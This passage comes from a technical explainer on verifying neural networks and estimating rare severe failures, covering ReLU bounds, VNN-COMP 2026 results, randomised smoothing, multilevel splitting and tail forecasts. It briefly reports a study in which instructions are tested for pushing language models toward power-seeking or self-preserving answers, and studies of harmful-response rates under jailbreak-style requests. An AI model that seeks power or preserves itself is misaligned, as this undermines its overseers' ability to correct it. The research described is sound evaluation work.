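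A verifier can enclose the bent ReLU function between two straight lines. For any $z$ between −1 and 3, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $0.75z + 0.75$ and at least $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for the sum and the lower line for the difference gives

$$f(x_1, x_2) \le 0.75(x_1 + x_2) + 0.75 - \alpha(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the limit is 3, no better than with intervals, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 2.5. The best choice is $\alpha = 0.75$, which cancels $x_1$ and gives a limit of 2.25, still above 2.

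Splitting the problem according to which units are on closes the remaining gap, because the network is linear within each case.

| Sum $x_1 + x_2$ | Difference $x_1 - x_2$ | Output | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or more | Zero or more | $2x_2$ | −2 to 2 |
| Zero or more | Zero or less | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| Zero or less | Zero or more | $x_2 - x_1$ | −2 to 0 |
| Zero or less | Zero or less | 0 | 0 |

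### Exact methods

Given enough time, splitting gives an exact answer for any ReLU network. But a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that avoids most of the splits.

Reluplex tries to prove that an output never exceeds a limit by searching for an input that breaks it. It treats the network's weighted sums as linear equations, and the budget and the broken limit as inequalities. Each ReLU unit gets one variable for its value before the function is applied and another for its value after. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. At first a unit's two values may not fit the ReLU function, for example with −1 before and 3 after. Reluplex corrects such pairs one at a time and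 splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. It ends with either an input that breaks the limit or a proof that there is none.

Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units. They proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

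They also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every such problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some networks will therefore probably always be too slow to verify exactly. Many real problems are much easier than the worst case, because a small perturbation budget leaves most units either always on or always off across the allowed inputs.

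Newer verifiers combine lines with splitting. The best known, α,β-CROWN, first encloses every ReLU between lines and adjusts slopes like $\alpha$ by gradient steps to tighten the limit. If the limit still isn't tight enough to finish the proof, the program picks a unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and calculates a new limit for each with that condition added. In the example with a budget of 1, it could prove that the output stays below 2.4 without splitting, but it would have to split to prove that the output stays below 2.1.

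### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. A verifier has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. The main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

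| Task | Parameters in each network | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

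A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. Some of the VGG-16 problems perturb a single pixel, which can leave most units fixed as active or inactive, while others perturb all 150,528 inputs. The transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines. No program proved any property of three traffic-sign networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems.

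The 94% is also not the share of ordinary inputs that a verifier can settle, because the designers of several tasks removed the problems that a basic method could prove, and some tasks are artificial. A deliberately simple entry, which ran a gradient search and then calculated bounds without splitting, solved 46%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

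Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, either a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate gave 955 wrong answers, at least partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, and NeuralSAT gave 94. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one, on a task that hides counterexamples where a gradient search has trouble finding them. SobolBox, which gave two, reports a property as proved when its sampled outputs leave no room for a violation. Its developer acknowledges that this isn't a real proof.

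Some false proofs probably went unnoticed. When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the organisers can reject a proof only if another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other program solved more than 123. But the designers of that task had already removed most problems with counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to produce proofs that others can check.

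Even a correct proof may not describe exactly what a computer does. Many verifiers are designed for exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds its results. When an output lies very close to a limit, rounding can determine whether it breaks the limit. The organisers now evaluate every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that violates a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't refute another program's proof.

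### Certified accuracy and undecided images

One of the 2026 tasks uses networks whose training was designed to make proofs easier. The task's designer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Its last column shows the range of possible robust accuracy, since each undecided image could turn out either way.

| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
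|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0 to 72.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3 to 74.6% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5 to 36.8% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6 to 35.9% |

At the smaller budget, the standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. Its certified accuracy could be lower only because proofs about it take longer. A tester choosing between them should also look at the results of a search.

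At the larger budget, there is hardly any doubt about these networks' robust accuracy, but it is low. The network with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench survives AutoAttack on 73.7% of images at the same budget, about twice the certified figure here. A better search could narrow the difference by finding more failures in that network, but even a perfect verifier could add only about 1.3 points to the certified figure.

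Methods that train a network so that a limit on its error can be proved often use intervals to calculate that limit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval limits can be very loose for an ordinary network but become tight if training penalises large limits. This training adapts the network to the method that will check it, which may leave it less able to fit the data.

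### Randomised smoothing

Another approach avoids the inside of the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for a technique that earlier researchers had proposed. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise.
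2. Make many copies of the input and add independent, normally distributed noise to every number in each copy.
3. Run the base classifier on the copies and return the most common label. This vote is the smoothed classifier's answer.
4. Use the votes to calculate a lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ on the probability of the winning label and an upper limit $\overline{p_B}$ on the probability of any other label.
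5. Calculate the radius within which the smoothed classifier's label cannot change:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

With only two labels, the other label's probability is at most $1 - \underline{p_A}$, so the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. If the noise level is 0.5 and the winning label's probability is at least 0.99, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16.

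Cohen and colleagues derive the formula by finding the base classifier that would lose its majority soonest as the input moves. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. With these numbers, the boundary lies 1.16 from the input. If the input moves 0.5 towards it, the label's probability falls from 99% to about 91%, and at 1.16 it reaches 50%. Every other base classifier that starts at 99% keeps its majority for at least that distance.

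A radius of 1.16 covers a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. Cohen and colleagues note that when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. If all 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph change equally, a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by only about three-quarters of a level.

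The guarantee holds with a stated confidence because the probabilities can't be calculated exactly and must be estimated from samples. Suppose 990 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on the label's probability is about 0.976, below the observed 0.99, which reduces the radius to just under 1. If all 1,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.23, and reaching 1.9 would take 100,000 copies that all agree. At this confidence level, up to about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong.

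The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its label anywhere inside the radius, and may be wrong on the original input. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but then runs the base classifier once per image to save time has no guarantee.

Unlike the verifiers of its time, smoothing worked on full ImageNet photographs. With a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of them, and the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67%. With a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy was 44%. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that smoothing typically needs tens of thousands of runs per input, and report a method that reduces the computation by almost a factor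 of ten.

Smoothing can also limit the size of a numerical error. Suppose a model's output always lies between 0 and 1, and let $h(x)$ be its average over noisy copies of $x$, with noise level $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that a perturbation can change $\Phi^{-1}(h(x))$ by at most its length divided by $\sigma$. For example, if a smoothed model with $\sigma = 0.5$ estimates a borrower's default risk at 5%, a perturbation of length 0.2 can raise that estimate to at most about 11%. The limit holds even if the base model is a decision tree whose output jumps, because averaging smooths the jumps.

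### Limits of a certificate

When a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, the model's error is at most its original error plus the certified limit on the output change. The original error must be included because a proof that the output barely changes does not show that the output is correct, and a model that gives every house the same price would also pass.

A certificate also covers only the stated budget and property, and budgets that allow a proof can be very small. One VNN-COMP task involves a camera moving through a room. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than a robot's ordinary movements.

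In the sentence-classification task, another difficulty is that the region tested may not match the possible paraphrases. The task's designers turned each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, then took the smallest box containing those points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a paraphrase that the designers did not generate may lie outside it. Many points in the box may also match no sentence, so a counterexample may not be a real paraphrase. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but this doesn't mean that 662 sentences have a paraphrase that the classifier gets wrong.

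Interval limits can become useless in deep networks. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, and added constants keep every ReLU on. Two layers double the original numbers, so the width of the true range doubles. The width calculated with intervals quadruples, because intervals treat the sum and the difference as unrelated. After 20 layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes", but says they work well in practice. Tracking linear relations gives the exact range in this example, but in a real network each ReLU that might switch adds some error, and removing that error takes more splits.

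### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, a single brightness level, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems undecided. Language models have many more layers, and their text inputs can't change by a small fraction of a word.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a version of zonotopes to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For 50 samples, it tests whether the predicted next word-piece stays the same under small numerical perturbations. At a radius of 0.002, it certifies 40% of the predictions. The radius applies to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it doesn't correspond to a number of changed words.

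The method multiplies part of its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% at the same radius, but a gradient search showed that two of its certificates at smaller radii were false. A factor of 2 removed both false certificates, and the search found no others in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is encouraging, but it is weaker than a proof that the factor is large enough.

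*Reluplex* and its successors verify a network without changing it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model so that properties of it can be proved. It replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model with a short program, then adjusts the model around it. The proofs cover that mechanism on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that they do not verify the original GPT-2.

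Smoothing looks better suited to large models because it only needs their outputs. But normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for words, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Researchers have therefore masked random words or changed the text in other ways. *CluCERT* (2025) criticises earlier methods for the computation needed to call a language model so many times, and tries to reduce it by filtering the altered texts. Its certified radius applies to the filtered input, so the guarantee also depends on the filter preserving the text's meaning.

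Guardrail classifiers have a narrower task, which is to screen prompts for harmful content. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) builds a statistical model of how harmful prompts look inside such a classifier, then calculates the share of that distribution that the classifier is certain to flag. At the best threshold, the share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. At a more cautious threshold, BERT's share rose to 100%. These figures apply only to prompts covered by the statistical model, which may not include new kinds of attack. The threshold also matters, because a classifier that flagged every prompt would reach 100% too.

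## Estimating how often severe failures occur

Estimating how often severe failures occur requires a sample of inputs from a stated distribution, because a search can only show that a severe failure exists and a proof can, at best, rule one out. When severe failures are rare, a sample of ordinary size may not contain any.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model passes $n$ independent tests. If its failure rate is $p$, the probability of passing them all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

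$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. If one of the 1,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.47%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

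A model with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time. But passing them all doesn't show whether the true rate is just under 0.3% or far lower. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

The tests must also be independent. Perturbed copies of the same house tend to pass or fail together, so ten copies of each of 100 houses count as fewer than 1,000 independent tests. If copies of the same house always passed or failed together, there would be only 100 independent tests, and the limit would be about 3%.

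The limit also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If 5% of the houses the model is used on are of a type missing from the test, and the model fails on all of them, its real failure rate is at least 5%, however many tests it has passed.

### How likely one prediction is to change

A tester can also estimate a rate for a single input. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Sebastian Scher and Andreas Trügler calculate the probability that an accidental change, such as a measurement error, will alter a classifier's prediction. The tester describes the likely errors in that input as a probability distribution, draws perturbed copies from it, and calculates the share that receive a different label.

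They tried this on a network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. The weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour, which differ more when the conditions are less certain. The researchers used these to estimate a separate error distribution for each prediction. Many predictions almost never changed, and none was more likely to change than to stay the same. However, ten versions are not quite enough for ten variables, because a covariance matrix estimated from them has zero variance in at least one direction. Like an invariance test, the method doesn't check whether a prediction is right.

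Scher and Trügler recommend the method only for inputs with few dimensions, because exploring the whole region around an input takes far too many samples when there are many. That is a good reason not to rely on sampling to find every failure, but estimating a share does not require exploring the whole region. With $N$ independent samples, the standard error of an estimated rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

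which does not depend on the number of dimensions. For a rate of 10% and 10,000 samples, it is 0.3 percentage points whether the input has ten dimensions or ten thousand. In their own experiment with 32 inputs, 20 repetitions gave almost identical results.

Describing realistic errors becomes harder with more inputs. Sampling also requires many samples when failures are rare, because the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ failures. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million samples if the model fails once in a million.

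### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero when the model fails. For the house-price model, where an error above 40 is a failure, the score could be the error minus 40. The method works as follows:

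1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs from the chosen distribution and score them.
2. Set a level that only the highest-scoring tenth of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies in proportion to the original distribution.
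5. Score the moved copies and set a higher level in the same way. Continue until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply together the shares that reached each level.

With $s$ as the score and $L_0 = -\infty < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ as the levels, the calculation is

$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

For the house-price model, the levels might be errors of 10, 17, 24, 30, 35 and 40. If a tenth of all inputs reach the first level, and a tenth of the inputs at each level reach the next, the failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

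Splitting takes far more model runs than its six batches of 10,000 inputs, because every small step also requires a run. Webb and colleagues used 1,000 steps per copy in their main experiment, so each round of moves can take 10 million runs. The first level needs no moves, so six levels take about 50 million runs, half the number that plain sampling needs to see 100 failures. Splitting is also somewhat more precise. If the moved copies are independent, each share has a relative error of 3% and the product has a relative error of about 7%.

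The table compares the two methods at equal precision.

| Failure rate | Levels | Runs with splitting | Runs with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 20 million | 370,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 50 million | 185 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 80 million | 123 billion |

With these settings, splitting wastes computation when failures are common but saves a great deal when they are very rare. Using fewer steps can reduce the computation, but the copies may then remain too similar to one another.

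Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that decides whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion samples per property. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On this network, cutting the number of steps from 1,000 to 100 made little difference to the estimates.

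The method also works with many inputs. On an image network with about 2 million parameters, its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two methods. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that researchers have also used splitting to estimate how often self-driving policies with many parameters fail.

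Another experiment shows why a tester might want to estimate the failure rate at each of several budgets. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. After about 20 passes through the training data, failures under changes of up to 0.3 began to increase.

If no failure exists, splitting may keep raising the level forever without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimated failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure probability of zero. This does not prove that no failure exists, because a small failure region may remain, and an attacker could look for it.

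The score must also rise gradually towards failure. If a decision tree returns only 0.05 or 0.40, and 0.40 counts as a failure, every safe input scores 0.05. The method then can't use the score to select the inputs close to failure as survivors.

### Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input $x$ in use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each failure counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, and each success counts as 0. The average over all tested inputs estimates the failure rate in use.

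Suppose a model fails only when normally distributed noise exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million draws. The tester can centre the noise at 4.75 instead of zero, so that half the draws cause a failure, and weight each failure by at most about 0.000012. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 draws, compared with 100 million draws of the original noise.

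The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the same model also fails when the noise is below −4.75, the shifted test will almost never draw such a value, so its estimate will be half the true rate. The results will still look just as consistent as before. Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly because importance sampling tends to work poorly with many inputs.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system could fail. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A simulator can add a disturbance at each moment of an encounter between two aircraft, such as a sensor error or a slow reaction from a pilot. A search procedure, often reinforcement learning, then looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision.

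For example, one collision might require a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in a million, while another requires three independent delays, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The search should select the delays, because their combined probability is 1 in 8,000. That figure is a lower limit on the failure rate, since other sequences may end in a collision too.

### Extending the tail of observed errors

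Sometimes a tester has many moderate errors but none as large as the one that matters. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values, gives a way to extrapolate. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the tester chooses a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which errors exceed it. If a share $\zeta$ of all errors $E$ exceed the threshold, the estimated probability of an error larger than $u + z$ is

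$$P(E > u + z) = \zeta\left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly larger errors become rare. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $\zeta e^{-z/\beta}$. If $\xi$ is positive, very large errors are more common than in that case, and if $\xi$ is negative, the errors have a maximum.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 house-price errors exceed 40, by an average of 10. With $\xi = 0$, the estimated probability of an error above 100 is about 1 in 40,000. With $\xi = 0.2$ and the same average excess, it is about 1 in 10,000. For errors above 200, the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 3,000. But with 100 observations, the estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data are barely enough to distinguish $\xi = 0$ from $\xi = 0.2$.

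The method assumes that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution as the errors that occur in use. It also assumes that the tail is smooth and that the threshold is high enough for the curve to fit. Raising the threshold excludes ordinary errors, which follow a different pattern, but leaves fewer observations.

A bounded output can break these assumptions. If software caps every predicted price at 900, many of the largest predictions may equal exactly 900, and a smooth curve can't describe so many identical values. The curve may also give some probability to impossible errors. A negative $\xi$ gives the curve a maximum, but if all the observed errors are far below it, they give little information about where it is.

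Jumps are more dangerous because they can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one house in 50,000 crosses a threshold in a decision tree and gets a price that is wrong by more than 300, while all other errors are below 100. A sample of 10,000 houses has about an 82% chance of missing every such case. If it does miss them, the curve with $\xi = 0$ would put the probability of an error above 300 at about 1 in 20 trillion.

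### Rare outputs in small language models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested whether such methods could estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models. They used three small models with one, two or four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, they chose 256 tokens that the model would predict next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

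Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that led to the chosen token. A third split the numbers inside the model into two parts and recombined them across inputs as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score. Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination, and fitting a normal distribution was barely better than guessing a constant.

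Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. The experiment was also much simpler than real use, since the random texts had no connection between one token and the next, and the behaviour was a single token.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same models and texts with a scoring rule that can handle a zero, and also applied multilevel splitting to the numbers inside the model. When the rule penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the other model. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because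 it tends to overestimate.

The "true" probabilities in this comparison are themselves uncertain. An output with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a relative error of about 48%. Splitting inside the model may also count internal states that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu did not test whether their results hold for larger models.

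### Forecasts for larger numbers of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict failures that a small test had missed. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows a given behaviour. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

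Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-3}$. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, which gives a probability of $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000. This extrapolation keeps the predicted probability below 1.

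The main experiment tested two older Claude models and their base versions on 19 kinds of request for dangerous information, with 100,000 generated queries for each kind. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

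Forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Some forecasts were therefore very poor, although the probabilities were often so small that the absolute errors were tiny.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact response, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per query and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

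Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predicted highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, on questions where no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

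A developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure than about the riskiest query. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$, that chance is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of 10,000 independent queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a severe failure, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63%.

These forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers checked them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries. The forecasts could also be wrong if the model's behaviour changes abruptly. For example, if a rare phrase triggers a behaviour, queries without that phrase may show no sign of it.

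### Newer estimates for full responses

Forecasts like these require a probability for each query, which can take thousands of responses to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of responses needed with importance sampling. They alter the numbers inside a model to make harmful responses more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original. They can also mix some of the original model's probabilities back in to avoid missing responses that the altered model would rarely give. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

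They also sent 313 harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times each. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another language model judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful response even from a model that never gave one.

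Splitting can also work on full responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically copy the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour and spend less computation on the rest. Every token still comes from the original model, so they do not need to build an unsafe version of it. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

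Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for another, so estimating the failure rate in actual use requires sampling wordings as well as responses.

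## From the size of an error to the size of the harm

A small error can do more harm than a large one, because harm depends on what someone does with the output. A predicted probability can be wrong by at most 1, but the loss from acting on it has no such limit. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 5% risk of default when the true risk is 95%, and a bank lends 1,000 euros. If a default wipes out the whole loan, the expected loss is 900 euros higher than the bank thinks. If the loan is 10 million euros and the true risk is 15% instead of the predicted 5%, the expected loss is 1 million euros higher than the bank thinks, about 1,100 times the gap on the small loan, even though the error in the probability is only 0.1 instead of 0.9.

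Some errors do no damage. If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, a prediction of 90% for a borrower whose true risk is 20% still leads to the right refusal. A prediction of 9% for a true risk of 11% is a much smaller error, but it leads to a loan the bank did not want to make. To measure harm, a tester therefore has to record the decision as well as the output.

### Putting a price on each failure

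The cost of a failure is the cost of the decision that followed from the output, minus the cost of the best decision available. If $a$ is the decision made after the perturbation, $y'$ is the correct answer and $c$ gives the cost of each decision, then

$$C = c(a, y') - \min_b c(b, y'),$$

where $b$ runs over all possible decisions. The average of $C$ over inputs drawn from the distribution in use is the expected cost per case. When all of a model's failures cost the same, this is the failure rate times the cost of one failure.

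| | Failure rate | Cost of each failure | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Model B | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 |

Model B fails a twentieth as often as model A but causes 25 times as much harm. An ordinary test could easily make model B look better, since 1,000 cases have a 37% chance of containing none of model B's failures, while model A would fail about 20 times.

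Costs are often harder to estimate than failure rates, but a rough figure may be enough. Here, model B is the more expensive choice if its failures cost more than 2,000 each, so an estimate of 50,000 could be 20 times too high without changing the ranking.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. If $\ell(u)$ is the loss that only a share $u$ of cases exceed, the expected shortfall for the worst share $q$ is

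$$\mathrm{ES}_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \ell(u)\,du.$$

The average harm in the worst 1% of cases is 100 for model A, because all of those cases are failures. It is 5,000 for model B, because a tenth of those cases are failures and the rest cause no harm.

For the worst 5%, the figures are 40 and 1,000, which have the same ratio as the expected costs. Whenever $q$ is larger than a model's failure rate and successes cost nothing, expected shortfall is the mean divided by $q$, so it ranks two such models the same way the mean does. The rankings can differ when losses are spread differently. Suppose model C costs 60 in every case because it always demands an extra document. Its mean is worse than model B's 50, but its expected shortfall for the worst 1% is 60, compared with model B's 5,000.

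The mean is the right measure for someone who faces many independent cases and can absorb the loss from any one of them. Over a million cases, model B's losses would total about 50 million, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 million. Expected shortfall should replace the mean when a single loss could ruin whoever bears it, or when failures tend to happen together and so don't average out. It also suits cases where the loss falls on someone who gets none of the benefit, such as a patient harmed by a model that does well on other patients.

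Banks have long used a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the loss that only a stated share of cases exceed. For model B at 1%, it is zero, and it would still be zero if each failure cost 50 million. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It advises banks to count the losses beyond such a limit, check whether they cluster, and compare losses with other percentiles too.

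Estimating expected shortfall takes more data than estimating the mean. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 tests is only ten cases, so rare failures need the same special sampling methods that testers use to estimate failure rates.

### Confidence, delay and irreversibility

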